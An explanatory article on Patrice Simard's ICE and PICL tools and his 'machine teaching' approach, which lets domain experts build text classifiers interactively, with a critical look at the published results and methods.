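# Patrice Simard's interactive model-building tools for non-experts: ICE and machine teaching

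## What problem were Simard's tools meant to solve?

Patrice Simard is a machine learning researcher who led work at Microsoft on tools that let people with no knowledge of machine learning build their own models. In machine learning, a computer learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Simard's group described its first tool, ICE (Interactive Classification and Extraction), in 2014. PICL (Platform for Interactive Concept Learning) followed, and the group used the term "machine teaching" for the wider study of how to make the person teaching such a system more productive. The intended users were domain experts, such as doctors or chefs, who understand the subject of a task but need not understand the underlying algorithm.

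Simard came to this from neural network research. In an interview with Microsoft Research (2019), he said he had spent eight years at Bell Labs in the group of Yann LeCun, Vladimir Vapnik, Yoshua Bengio and Léon Bottou. The dblp bibliography page *Patrice Y. Simard* lists papers with all four, including a 1994 paper with Bengio on why neural networks have trouble learning connections between distant parts of a sequence. At Microsoft he founded a research group for documents, started the research arm of a laboratory called Live Labs, and then moved to adCenter, the company's advertising platform. He took a management post there, decided after six months that he was not qualified for it, and stayed three more years as chief scientist. Bottou, who later co-authored the ICE paper, wrote in 2010 that Simard had talked him into joining Microsoft too. The machine teaching effort began around 2012,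 when Simard returned to Microsoft Research, and his team moved to the Office division in 2019. GeekWire (2021) reported that he then left after the company decided to commit more heavily to deep learning. In November 2020 he co-founded the start-up Intelus to continue pursuing machine teaching.

Simard's earlier advice was more conventional. In 2003, he, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that the most important practice was to get as large a training set as possible. According to Microsoft's 2019 feature *Machine teaching*, he began to think differently when he noticed that nearly all the papers at machine learning conferences were about improving algorithms on carefully curated benchmarks. Benchmark examples are already labeled, but someone who wants a model for their own task usually starts with no labels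 and has to spend time or money to get each one.

### A detector of book reviews

In *ICE* (2014), Simard, Chickering and colleagues give the example of a search company that wants to separate book reviews from other web pages. The company needs a classifier, a model that assigns each page to a class, here "book review" or "not a book review". If it also wanted to find the reviewed book's title, it would need an extractor, which marks segments within a page.

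A label is a person's answer for one page, such as "yes, this is a book review." A feature is a function that gives each page a value the model can use, such as how often words like "novel" and "author" occur in it. In logistic regression, a simple and common method, the training algorithm gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values for a page and turns the sum into a probability. It adjusts the weights until pages labeled "yes" tend to get high probabilities and the others low ones. The classifier then marks a page as positive if its probability passes a threshold.

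Precision and recall measure how well the classifier does. Suppose a collection of a million pages contains 100 book reviews, and the classifier marks 120 pages, of which 80 are reviews. Its precision, the share of marked pages that are reviews, is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Its recall, the share of all the reviews that it finds, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall.

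Accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here, because a classifier that rejected every page would be right 99.99% of the time. Small error rates can also mislead. A classifier that caught all 100 reviews but wrongly accepted 1% of the other pages would also produce about 10,000 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 1%. Simard and his colleagues call a task in which the class being sought is rare a lopsided problem.

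One way to reduce the number of labels needed is active learning, in which the system chooses which examples a person labels next. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual criterion, which is to pick the examples the model is least certain about. Choosing well matters a great deal when positives are rare, because most pages then have almost no chance of being positive. But the system needs a model before it can measure uncertainty, and training that first model requires labels.

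### The usual loop, and who does what in it

Simard and colleagues describe the standard way of building such a detector as a repeated cycle of collecting data, labeling it, designing features, training, and evaluating. In *Machine Teaching: A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) describe the people involved, based on what they had seen in product groups.

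A "problem owner", the person who wants the detector, collects the pages and writes guidelines on what counts as a book review. The owner sends most of the labelling, perhaps 50,000 examples, to outside workers and checks their labels. If the guidelines are wrong or the sample is unsuitable, the owner starts over. A machine learning expert chooses the algorithm and its settings, including regularisation, which limits how closely the model can fit the labelled examples. Engineers write or adjust the features, which for book reviews might be short runs of words that are more common in reviews than elsewhere. The team evaluates the model on labelled pages held out of training, then tries it on a fraction of live traffic. If the results are disappointing, the team goes back to the features or all the way to collecting pages.

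Domain experts have a small part in the workflow that Amershi and colleagues describe. They supply data, answer questions about the subject and comment on results, but always work through machine learning practitioners. An expert on book reviews can say that the model is wrong but can't do much about it directly.

### Ten million pages

For a rare class the collecting step is already a serious obstacle. Suppose that one web page in 10,000 is a book review and that a good model needs about 1,000 examples of them. A uniform random sample of *n* pages contains on average *n*/10,000 reviews, so

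1,000 positives × 10,000 pages per positive = 10,000,000 pages to label.

Labeling that many pages at ten seconds each would take nearly 28,000 hours, or about fourteen years of full-time work for one person. The outsourced batch of 50,000 would contain, on average, five book reviews. Both inputs are illustrative, and the number of labels needed falls in proportion as the class gets more common. If one page in a hundred were a book review, 100,000 labels would be enough. But many things people want to find on the web or in a company's files are rare.

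In practice, teams therefore bias the sample. They might search for the phrase "book review" and label the results, half of which could be genuine. This gives them enough positives, but the sample no longer looks like the web on which the model has to run. Reviews that never use the phrase are missing. The negatives all contain the phrase, so the model is trained to separate reviews from bookshop listings but not from sports reports. The share of positives is also 5,000 times too high, which distorts the model's probabilities. According to Simard and colleagues, drawing a biased sample that still produces a model that works on unbiased data is a difficult machine learning problem.

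### Too few experts

Because of that difficulty, the loop needs a machine learning expert at more than one step, which is the first of the two faults they find in it. Sampling requires an expert, and feature design can too, because a feature that works well with one training algorithm may do little for another. Experts are scarce and expensive, so organisations build models only where the expected gain covers the cost of an expert's time.

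"No one has really built a machine learning tool for the layman," Simard said in Microsoft's *The next evolution of machine learning*. He had in mind small tasks particular to one organisation. Alicia Edelman Pelton, a program manager in his group, gave the example of a company that wants to know how many price quotes it sent out last year and how many led to a sale. To find out, someone has to separate the quotes from contracts and invoices. No labelled set exists for this, and each salesperson may write quotes a little differently. Normally, the company would send thousands of documents to outside labellers, spend months correcting errors with them, and then look for an expert to build the model.

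In 2017, Simard and colleagues wrote of "millions" of opportunities for specialised models. They based the figure on the possible combinations of categories, domains and tasks but offered no count, so it is better read as an ambition than as a measure of demand. They were concerned with tasks for which unlabelled data is plentiful but every label has to come from a person who understands the question. This excludes a large part of machine learning. In click prediction, for instance, each visitor produces a label automatically by clicking or not clicking on a link, and they concede that a more powerful algorithm or more hardware may be the better investment there.

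### When the definition changes

The product-group loop is also slow. One pass, up to the test on live traffic, typically takes weeks, so teams try to make few passes and buy as many labels as they can each time. Simard and colleagues point out that this becomes a problem when somebody changes their mind.

Suppose the first book-review model marks many magazine reviews as book reviews. These are errors under the guidelines, but the designer looks at them and decides that magazine reviews do belong in the class. Every magazine review in the training set now has the wrong label, and nobody can tell which pages those are, because the labelers recorded only "no" and not the reason. If magazine reviews made up 2% of a batch of 50,000, then 1,000 of the labels the company had already paid for would be wrong, and somebody would have to go back through the negatives to find them.

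There is some evidence that people can't settle the definition of a class before they start labelling. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, use the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a class during labelling. Amershi (2016) reported in a talk that nine machine learning experts had labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average they agreed with themselves on 81.7% of the pages, so they changed their answers on about 37. Some of those changes must be carelessness, but random slips should run about equally in both directions, and for six of the nine the changes were lopsided enough to fail a statistical test of symmetry. So even among these experts, most had apparently changed their idea of what belonged in the class. Nine is a small group, though, and four weeks is longer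 than many labelling jobs last.

Outsourcing the labelling makes the problem worse, because written guidelines then have to convey the definition. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, observe that writing complete guidelines is often prohibitive even for concepts that seem simple, and that labellers fill the gaps with their own interpretations. Screening out bad workers doesn't help, because the inconsistency comes from the gaps in the guidelines.

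The same slow loop also occurs outside web search and Microsoft. Amershi and colleagues recount how a team that included Rich Caruana worked with biochemists to group protein structures into a taxonomy. The team would compute a grouping and meet with the biochemists, who would object that two proteins should not be together or that a cluster was too small. The team would then adjust the parameters before the next meeting. Eventually, out of frustration, the team wrote new algorithms that let people try many groupings in a single sitting.

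### Models that nobody dares switch off

A model can still need work after it is deployed. Simard and colleagues write that a finished model may run well for months and then break for almost any reason, such as a change in the incoming data, the loss of an old feature, a new definition of the problem, or a security update that breaks the code. By then the expert or the key engineer may have left for another company, nobody has kept versions of the labels or features, and nobody remembers quite how the data was put together. At a Microsoft conference in 2016, a panel host asked the audience for their worst nightmare in building these systems. The first woman to answer described the same problem, in which a team has a good model, needs to tweak it, and finds that it cannot reproduce it. She said she had seen this hundreds of times in Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

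Simard calls the result "ML litter". In the Microsoft Research interview, he gave the example of a recipe classifier. Its first release confuses cooking recipes with numerical recipes, but after several more rounds it works as intended. Six months later it has drifted, and no one can rebuild it. Someone asks why the company still runs it and takes it down. Other teams immediately protest because their own models use its output as a feature, so the classifier goes back up, although nobody knows whether it still performs to specification.

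The group never measured how common this is. The evidence is Simard's own experience and the testimony of colleagues, but it matches a warning from another large company, Google. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Machine Learning* that machine learning systems easily run up massive maintenance costs after a quick early success.

Simard and colleagues add that the usual practice of training one large model on one large set of labels makes repair harder. A retrained model can have better average accuracy and still fail on pages that the old one got right. Where predictability matters, the team then has to test the whole model again. Because the model has no separate parts to inspect, most people cannot find the cause of the new failures.

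Simard's proposed solution is to put one domain expert in charge of the whole process. The person who decides what counts as a book review also finds and labels the examples, supplies the features and reviews the errors. The software retrains the model in the background within seconds, and the expert does not need to understand the theory behind the training.

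## How does ICE work, and how good were the models built with it?

ICE is a Windows desktop program connected to a cluster of servers. The servers hold a large pool of unlabelled items, such as web pages or things people have said to a voice assistant. One person, whom Simard calls the teacher, works through the pool from a single screen. For example, the teacher might want a classifier that finds cooking recipes.

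### A session

ICE starts with no labels and therefore no model. The teacher picks at least one feature, types a query such as "recipe", and labels some of the results "yes" or "no". This first batch is bound to be skewed. Simard, Chickering and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active labeling for computer-human interactive learning*, a patent they filed in 2013, that the query "recipe" would find "Numerical Recipes" and miss "Cooking Adventures".

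Once the teacher submits the labels, ICE splits them at random into a training set and a test set. It then trains several models with different amounts of regularisation and keeps the one that does best on labels left out of training. The best choice changes as labels come in. With handwritten digits, a neural network beats a simple linear model when there are 1,000 examples of each digit but does far worse with fewer than 30. ICE switches automatically, so the teacher doesn't need to know what regularisation is.

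The new model then scores every page in the pool with its estimated probability of being a recipe, and ICE uses the scores to choose what the teacher labels next. Nearly all pages score close to 0, and labelling those is mostly wasted effort. Pages close to 1 are scarce. Active learning usually selects pages around 0.5, but Simard and colleagues warn that these may be ambiguous even to a person, so labelling them can take a lot of time and add little. They prefer to alternate between pages around 0.75 and pages around 0.25. If the scores are accurate, one page in four around 0.75 is not a recipe, and labelling pages there improves precision. Around 0.25, one page in four is a recipe that the model would have rejected, and labelling pages there improves recall.

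ICE fills in the model's predicted label for each page it shows, so the teacher only has to change the wrong ones. Making these corrections also gives the teacher a sense of where the model is weak. A review panel lists the teacher's labels next to the model's predictions and can show, for example, only the false positives. Teachers can also edit their earlier labels immediately, either to fix a mistake or because, as with the magazine reviews, they changed their minds about what belongs in the class.

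Labeling gets faster as a session goes on. Williams, Niraula and colleagues tested ICE on a voice assistant in *Rapidly scaling dialog systems with interactive learning* (2015) and timed a developer building a detector for questions about a film's length. The first 100 labels took 28 minutes, and the last 100 of 600 took nine. Early on, the developer had to search for examples and set up features. Later, the model could pick out examples, and its predicted labels were often right.

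### Features, and when to add one

ICE offers three kinds of features. Built-in features include bag-of-words, which records the words or phrases in a text without their order, and edge detectors for images. The second kind is a previously trained model. For example, a teacher who wants to find pictures of mountains can use an indoor/outdoor classifier as a feature. Teachers can also define their own features. For text, the main type is the dictionary, an editable list of related words.

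A teacher building a recipe classifier might make an "ingredients" dictionary containing "flour", "butter" and "onion". A later paper, *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification* (Jandot, Simard and colleagues, 2016), sets the value of a dictionary feature to log(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of matches in the document. A page with 100 matches therefore gets about twice the value of a page with ten. All the words in a dictionary share one weight, so if the teacher includes "turnip", the model can use it even if no labelled page contains it. To help teachers complete their dictionaries, ICE suggests more words from sources such as Wikipedia's information boxes.

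When the model makes a mistake, the teacher has to decide whether to add a feature or more labels. Simard and colleagues suggest comparing errors on the training set with errors on the test set. Suppose the model mistakes a page about mixing cement for a recipe because it has similar measurements and instructions. The teacher labels the page "no", which adds it to the training set, and ICE retrains the model. If the model still accepts the page, its features probably have values too similar to those of real recipes for any choice of weights to separate them. More labels won't help much, but a new feature, such as a dictionary of ingredients, might. If the model is right on training pages but wrong on test pages, the features may be good enough, and the model probably needs more labeled examples like the pages it gets wrong.

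This is only a rule of thumb, because a training error can also come from a wrong label. In the procedure the Microsoft researchers published in 2017, the teacher corrects any labelling errors before adding a feature.

### How ICE stays fast

Training takes little computation because one person produces only a few hundred or a few thousand labels, but scoring takes much more because each new model has to run over the whole pool. ICE keeps the text of the pages, the feature values and the scores in memory instead of reading them from disk. It also keeps all the data for a page on one machine, which can then score the page without fetching data from the others.

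Simard and colleagues reported a benchmark on 35 million web pages spread over 35 machines. The full data set, with images of the pages, took up 4.5 terabytes, but the text and layout that ICE held in memory took up 182 gigabytes. A linear classifier using precomputed dictionary features scored all the pages in about two seconds. Scanning those scores for pages in a given range took less than 250 milliseconds.

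Scoring takes longer with bigger pools and slower models, so ICE does not make the teacher wait for it to finish. Every page keeps its most recent score. When a new model is ready, ICE interrupts the current scoring run and continues from the same place with the new model, overwriting old scores. The pool may then contain scores from several models, so ICE calibrates them to make a score of 0.7 mean roughly the same thing for each. It can also rescore a page with the latest model just before showing it. With too few machines, more scores are out of date and the choice of pages gets worse, but the teacher can keep working.

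### Three web classifiers

In the 2014 paper, Simard and colleagues report one experiment on model quality, and they call it preliminary. They took pages from the Open Directory Project, a web directory that people had sorted into categories by hand, and split them into 330,398 for training and 140,839 for testing. Members of the ICE team each chose a category they knew and built a classifier for it from scratch, without seeing the directory's labels. The baseline was a logistic regression model with 10,000 bag-of-words features, trained on all 330,398 labels.

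| | Cooking | Mathematics | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pages in the class | 8% | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| Hours of work in ICE | 6.9 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Labels given in ICE | 767 | 588 | 406 |
| Features used in ICE | 68 | 66 | 32 |
| Recall at 80% precision, ICE | 90% | 31% | 43% |
| Recall at 80% precision, baseline | 93% | 50% | 82% |

Simard and colleagues wrote that the ICE classifiers "match" the traditional ones, especially at high precision. That's fair for cooking, but at 80% precision the mathematics model found only 62% as many of the right pages as the baseline did, and the video games model found 52% as many. With a few hours of work, one person achieved between half and nearly all of the recall that the baseline achieved with 330,398 labels. This is still a very good result for someone who has no labels, because labelling the full training set at ten seconds per label would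 take more than 900 hours.

The comparison is also a little unfair to ICE. The baseline was trained on the directory editors' labels, and the test used those labels too, so when a teacher disagreed with the editors about what counts as mathematics, the ICE model was marked wrong. The paper gives no estimate of how much of the gap this explains.

The design also favours ICE because the participants belonged to the team that made it. Simard and colleagues say that machine learning expertise gave no specific advantage and that the best classifiers did not come from the machine learning experts, but all the participants presumably knew ICE far better than a new user would. With only one result per category, it's also impossible to tell whether cooking is an easier class or had a better teacher.

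The classes were also fairly common. Even the rarest, video games, was 170 times as common as the book reviews in the group's one-in-10,000 example, and 406 pages drawn at random would have included about seven pages about video games. So the experiment is a weak test of whether a teacher can find and learn a very rare class.

Models trained on the labels from the ICE sessions did better when the researchers replaced the teachers' dictionaries with the standard 10,000 bag-of-words features. This was the most awkward result for the group. It seems the teachers had chosen useful pages to label, but their hand-made features were worse than an off-the-shelf set that took them no effort. Some dictionaries were noisy and others incomplete. The video games teacher, for example, did not know that a "clan" is a group of people who play together, so the model missed pages about clans. A bag-of-words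 model can learn such a word from the labelled pages even if the teacher never thought of it.

### Dictionaries that match by context

The group replied that the dictionaries had been matching too literally. For example, a dictionary of US state abbreviations contains "in" for Indiana and "or" for Oregon, so it matches nearly every English page. Simard and colleagues proposed matching on the surrounding words instead. They said such dictionaries had been "far superior" in the few cases they had looked at, but gave no figures in 2014.

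Two years later, Jandot and colleagues described a method that looks at the words on either side of each position in a text, in windows of increasing size, and estimates the probability that a word from a given dictionary belongs there. The resulting feature counts the positions where that probability passes a threshold. With a dictionary of months, "may" got a probability of almost 1 in the list "june 2008 may 2008 april 2008", and about 0.002 in "as you may, or may not have noticed". The method can also match words that are missing from the dictionary, such as misspellings, if the surrounding words fit.

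They tested it on the same split of the web directory with two new categories, health and music. They measured the chance that a model scores a random positive page above a random negative one. Guessing would give 50%. On health, literal dictionaries reached 86.4%, bag-of-words 93.3% and context dictionaries 95.1%. On music, the figures were 94.1%, 95.3% and 96.7%. The researchers had picked the 300 training pages to suit the bag-of-words model, so if anything the test favored bag-of-words over dictionaries. On plain accuracy, though, bag-of-words was slightly ahead in both categories.

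This answers much of the objection. But the evidence covers only two categories, the researchers built the dictionaries themselves, and the improvement came from a better matching algorithm they had designed. It doesn't show that an ordinary teacher's word lists add something that bag-of-words lacks.

### A compliment detector for Cortana

The best early evidence about an outside user comes from Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant. The designer of its small-talk feature, who was not a machine learning expert, wanted to detect compliments such as "Cortana you're great". According to Williams and colleagues, the designer spent 135 minutes in ICE and labelled 2,254 utterances, about half of them as compliments. The detector then ran in Cortana's live service.

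To check the detector, the researchers drew a random sample of 144,000 live utterances. It marked 1,160 of them as compliments, and the researchers labelled all of these by hand. Precision was between 97.7% and 99.9%, depending on how they counted remarks like "that's great", which may not be aimed at the assistant.

Williams and colleagues couldn't measure recall, because that would have meant finding the compliments the detector had missed among nearly 143,000 other utterances. They labeled 512 random utterances and found one or two compliments, which puts the upper confidence limit on the true rate at 1.1% or 1.4%, depending on which count is right. The detector marked 0.8% of utterances as compliments, and they concluded that its recall was reasonable. That may be so, but if 1.4% of utterances were compliments, the detector was finding a little under 60% of them.

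The comparison with random labelling is more convincing. The designer had found more than a thousand compliments. If 0.5% of utterances are compliments, a random sample of 2,254 utterances would include about 11, far too few to train a classifier.

Williams and colleagues also built detectors for three kinds of question about films. Each detector took 600 to 1,173 labels and 90 to about 180 minutes of work. They checked the first 150 unseen utterances that each detector accepted. Precision was 93% for requests for a director's films, 89% for questions about who directed a film, and 81% for questions about running time. The running-time detector wrongly accepted "How long is Burger King open" because "Burger" and "King" are both film titles.

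A detector for requests to delete a calendar entry took 60 minutes and 470 labels to build. It marked 114 of three million unseen utterances, and 88% of those were correct. That is about 100 true hits, or one in 30,000 utterances, which is much closer to the problem ICE was designed for than anything in the web experiment. The detector must have missed some requests, so the true rate was probably higher. Still, ICE could evidently produce a fairly precise detector for something very rare. The paper doesn't say whether the developers of the film and calendar detectors had machine learning training, so the evidence about non-experts comes only from the one Cortana designer.

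### Scores from labels the teacher chose

An ordinary ICE user has to rely on the precision and recall that ICE displays, because they have no labelled directory to test against and no research team to check 1,160 hits. ICE computes both figures from the part of the user's own labels that it set aside for testing. These pages were not used for training, but the user and the system chose them, so they don't resemble the pool as a whole.

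Suppose a detector catches 90% of compliments and wrongly accepts 2% of everything else. On a test set that is half compliments, its precision is 98%. In live traffic where 0.8% of utterances are compliments, 100,000 utterances would yield 720 correct hits and about 1,980 false alarms, so precision would fall to 27%. The real Cortana detector's precision did not fall this way. One likely reason is that many of the negatives in a teacher's test set are there because they were hard to classify, and the model makes fewer mistakes on typical ones. The displayed figure may therefore be too high or too low, and the teacher can't easily tell which.

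Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, measured this bias by simulating a user who labelled 200 Amazon reviews in batches of ten. They used F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. When the system picked the reviews it was least certain about, the estimated F1 ended up more than 0.1 too low on three of four tasks. It was too high on the fourth, which had the rarest class (6% of reviews). Searching for examples made the early estimates too high on the two tasks about product categories. But an initial search produced a better model for the rarest class, so they still recommend it.

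Their remedy was to pick two reviews in each batch at random and estimate performance only from those. This removed much of the bias but made the estimates noisier. It would help little with a very rare class, because the random sample would contain hardly any positives. Another approach is to correct the estimate mathematically. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes Farquhar and colleagues' unbiased estimator, which reweights actively chosen test labels. But such corrections generally require knowing how likely each item was to be picked, and nobody can say how likely a teacher was to think of a particular search.

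In the patent, Simard and colleagues concede that discovering examples along the way violates the usual assumption that training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution, and that for a very rare class "one may never know what the recall is". They propose tracking the number of true positives the model finds, which they estimate by multiplying its precision by the number of items it marks. Because the total number of positives in the pool is fixed, recall rises in proportion to this number. Williams and colleagues used the same reasoning on their calendar detector. After 30 more minutes of corrections in a second tool, it marked 134 utterances instead of 114 at the same precision, so its recall had risen by about 18%, although the recall itself was still unknown. In 2017 the researchers at Microsoft still described judging a model's quality in this setting as difficult,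 and left it outside the scope of their paper.

Teachers are most likely to miss the kinds of pages they don't know about. Simard and colleagues imagine someone who builds a recipe classifier without having heard of African recipes, and learns of them only when users complain. They argue that active learning will bring up such pages, so the teacher only has to recognise them. This works in some cases but not others. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained classifiers for classes that made up about 1% of the data, starting with examples from only one part of the class. On news articles, nearly every method of choosing what to label recovered the missing part. For hate speech against religious groups, they started with examples aimed only at Muslims. When the system then selected the comments it was least certain about, the final model caught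 2% of the hate speech aimed at other religions, compared with 17% when comments were selected at random. The early model had classified those comments with high confidence as negative, so the system rarely selected them for labelling.

They sampled around 0.5, whereas ICE samples around 0.25 and 0.75, and their simulated labellers could not search again or add features. But ICE's sampling would also miss pages that the model scores close to 0. An ICE teacher can type a new query at any time, which would find the African recipes if the teacher thought to look for them.

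## How do features, schemas and decomposition carry an expert's knowledge?

ICE's successor, PICL, dates from 2015 and works in much the same way. Microsoft's *Platform for Interactive Concept Learning (PICL)* describes a status bar that shows which of the teacher's actions the current model does not reflect yet. Pelton and Verwey write in *Tech Showcase* that engineers could build their own interfaces on PICL for a particular subject. In 2019 it still handled only text, Simard told Microsoft Research, but teachers could use it to extract things like menus, job histories from résumés and price quotes from emails.

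In 2017, Simard and colleagues proposed machine teaching as a discipline of its own. They defined machine learning research as improving the learner through better algorithms, and machine teaching research as making the teacher more productive at building models. Machine learning researchers measure accuracy on a given set of labels, while machine teaching researchers measure results against human effort, such as the hours a person spends. Simard and colleagues concede that some topics belong to both, such as curriculum learning, in which an algorithm gets its examples in a deliberate order.

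Simard and colleagues modeled machine teaching on programming. The teacher's labels, features and schemas are the source code, and the learning algorithm is a compiler that turns them into a working model. Teachers shouldn't have to know which learning algorithm they are using. An expert who tunes the algorithm by hand will always beat generic settings, but Simard and colleagues accept some loss of performance, as programmers did when they gave up writing machine code.

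Other researchers use "machine teaching" to mean finding the smallest training set that will teach a given concept to a given algorithm. Suppose the concept is "numbers above 50" and the algorithm puts its boundary halfway between the nearest positive and negative examples. A teacher who knows both facts needs only two examples, 49 and 51. Xiaojin Zhu, a leading figure in that line of work, co-wrote *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* (Meek, Simard and Zhu, 2016), which points out that the classical theory leaves out features entirely. That theory also assumes the teacher knows the exact rule in advance. Simard's teacher can recognise a recipe but can't write down the rule, and wouldn't need machine learning if they could.

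### Licence plates

Simard uses the example of buying a car to explain why labels are a poor way to pass on knowledge. Suppose he takes someone to a car park and points out good and bad cars. The learner might conclude that good cars have licence plates with an even second digit, and that rule might fit every label.

When labels are few, a learner is quite likely to find an irrelevant rule that fits them. A yes/no rule that has nothing to do with cars has about one chance in 1,024 of matching ten evenly split labels. If the learner considers a thousand such rules, about one will fit by luck. Each further label removes about half of the accidental rules, but a model that can weigh 10,000 different words has an enormous number of rules to choose from.

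People teaching other people would tell them to look at a car's price, crash tests and fuel consumption. These features exclude irrelevant details such as licence plates from the start, but the learner still needs labels to learn how much safety is worth in money.

Companies already write this kind of knowledge down in their labelling guidelines, where they explain, for instance, that a page is a recipe because it has a list of ingredients. Simard finds it ironic that outside workers then turn the explanation into 50,000 yes/no answers, and companies use an algorithm to try to recover it from them. He wanted to put the guidelines into the system directly.

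Simard and colleagues go further and claim that features chosen by a teacher are "immune to over-training", meaning that they won't just fit accidents of the training set. A teacher knows that the word "recipe" is a better clue than "the", even if "the" happens to work better on the pages labelled so far. This knowledge gives the teacher an advantage over automatic selection, but "immune" is too strong. The claim depends on the teacher choosing features independently of the training set, and in the group's own procedure the teacher adds them in response to training errors. The model can also give a sensible feature a bad weight.

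### Botanical gardens, tennis and golf

Features help the algorithm, but sub-concepts can help the teacher even when they do nothing for the algorithm. Suppose a teacher building a classifier for gardening pages labels pages about botanical gardens as positive, then later decides that visiting a botanical garden is entertainment and doesn't count. As with the magazine reviews, someone would have to find and relabel every such page.

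Simard and colleagues suggest labelling them as "botanical garden" from the outset, and stating separately that botanical gardens belong to gardening. The teacher can then move the whole group out of gardening, or back in, by changing that one relation. This takes the same work for 150 pages as for 15,000. But the teacher has to notice the doubtful group early. Nobody had thought to label the magazine reviews separately, so this method would have helped only with pages labelled after someone noticed the problem.

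A schema is a set of such relations. For example, a teacher can state that tennis implies sport and that tennis and soccer exclude each other. Labelling a page "tennis" then also labels it as sport and as not soccer. If the teacher decides golf isn't a sport for this task, changing the relation updates the implied label on every golf page. Schemas can also constrain extractors, for instance by requiring the zip code in an address to come after the state.

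A wrong relation causes errors on the same scale. A news page might cover both a tennis final and a soccer match, and a schema that makes tennis and soccer mutually exclusive would force a wrong answer on every such page.

### One or the other, but not both

Decomposition means building a complex concept from simpler ones, each of which may be its own model. ICE already let teachers use a trained model as a feature, and the 2017 paper made this the centre of the method. Simard and colleagues use a small example to show why decomposition is sometimes necessary.

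Take two features, A and B, each with the value 1 or 0. The teacher wants a model that accepts an item if it has A or B but not both, a function known as exclusive-or. A linear model such as logistic regression gives the item a score of *w*₁A + *w*₂B + *c*. For any choice of weights,

score(A only) + score(B only) = score(both) + score(neither),

because each side adds up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*. But the task needs both scores on the left to be above the threshold and both on the right to be below it, so the two sums can't be equal. More labels won't help.

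The teacher can get around this by first building a model for "A and B". A linear model can do that, since A + B is greater than 1.5 only when both are present. With its output as a third feature, exclusive-or becomes linear too:

| A | B | A and B | A + B − 2(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any threshold between 0 and 1 now gives the right answer in all four cases. In a real task, though, the teacher has to identify the missing sub-concept themselves.

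Simard and colleagues believe that people can learn to decompose a problem, as programmers do. They asked dozens of software engineers whether they could write the game Tetris, and whether they could do it in a month. All said they could write it, and their answers about the month ranged from "I think so" to asking why it would take more than two days. Simard's group also asked a handful of machine learning experts the same two questions about teaching a machine to recognise kitchen utensils as well as they could themselves, and only one confidently said yes to both. The group thinks the engineers were confident because programmers know how to split Tetris into parts, such as scoring, input and display, that they can build and test separately.

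This was an informal poll, and the engineers may have been confident because of the task rather than because they were good at decomposition. Tetris has exact rules, whereas nobody can write down exactly what makes something a spatula. The group also admits that decomposition takes time to learn. It estimates that a smart student can learn the elements of a programming language in a week or two but needs six to twelve months of practice to be able to write Tetris.

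### The teaching algorithm

The 2017 paper combines these tools into one procedure:

1. As long as the model gets every training example right, look for an example elsewhere in the pool that it gets wrong. Stop if the model is good enough.
2. Add that example to the training set with the correct label, and retrain.
3. If the model still gets a training example wrong, check the labels and correct any mistakes.
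4. If the labels are right, add or edit a feature, build a sub-concept as a new feature, or change the schema. Then retrain and continue.

The group calls an error feature blindness if it remains when the labels are correct, because no feature lets the model tell the two classes apart, as with the cement page that looked like a recipe. If the gardening model keeps accepting a page with a botanical garden's opening hours, the teacher could add a dictionary with words like "tickets" and "visitors". If that isn't enough, the teacher can search the pool for more botanical garden pages, train a separate classifier on them, and feed its output into the gardening model.

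The success of this loop depends on three assumptions. First, the tool must offer features expressive enough to capture any meaningful difference a person can see between two documents of different classes. A code computed from a document's exact text would separate any two documents, but a model couldn't generalise from it. If teachers could write features as arbitrary programs, they would have to become engineers. Simard and colleagues make the tool's designers responsible for providing suitable features.

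Second, the pool of unlabelled examples has to include every important kind of document and enough examples for each sub-concept. The proportions don't have to match those in actual use. They advise collecting data indiscriminately, because storage costs next to nothing compared with a teacher's time. Third, the learning algorithm has to find a function that fits the labels whenever the features allow one. Any algorithm that does this can replace any other, although the teacher may have to teach some more after a switch.

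From this they conclude that a well-taught model should be right on any example, whatever mix of documents it encounters, just as a sorting function works on any list. The comparison is hard to accept because sorting has an exact definition, so a programmer can prove that a function does it correctly. The gardening teacher has only a finite number of corrected errors to go on, and can even exclude ambiguous pages by marking them "don't care".

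Simard and colleagues leave open how to find errors efficiently and how to know when to stop. To find errors, they suggest searching with combinations of concepts. A teacher of a recipe classifier might look for pages that score high on "nutrition proteins" but low on the current model, or discover insect recipes by searching for "source of proteins". They dismiss sampling the pages the model is least certain about as "trivial and uninteresting". As for stopping, they say the teacher could stop when the time budget runs out. These are large gaps, because the procedure depends on the errors the teacher finds.

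### When should a teacher add a feature?

The procedure lets the teacher add a feature only to fix a training error. Simard and colleagues argue that this removes the need for traditional regularisation, because the model never gets more freedom than necessary. A year earlier, Meek and colleagues had analysed this rule, which they call error-driven featuring, by counting how many labels a teacher would need with and without it.

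The effect of adding a feature depends on the algorithm. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new item the label of the labelled item with the most similar feature values. Every feature counts towards similarity, so an irrelevant one can make items that belong together less similar. In an example with nine objects, a single good feature lets the teacher specify the concept with three labels. Adding a second good feature reduces this to two, but adding a bad one instead raises it to seven. In larger collections, the number of extra labels needed because of a bad feature has no fixed limit and can grow with the number of objects.

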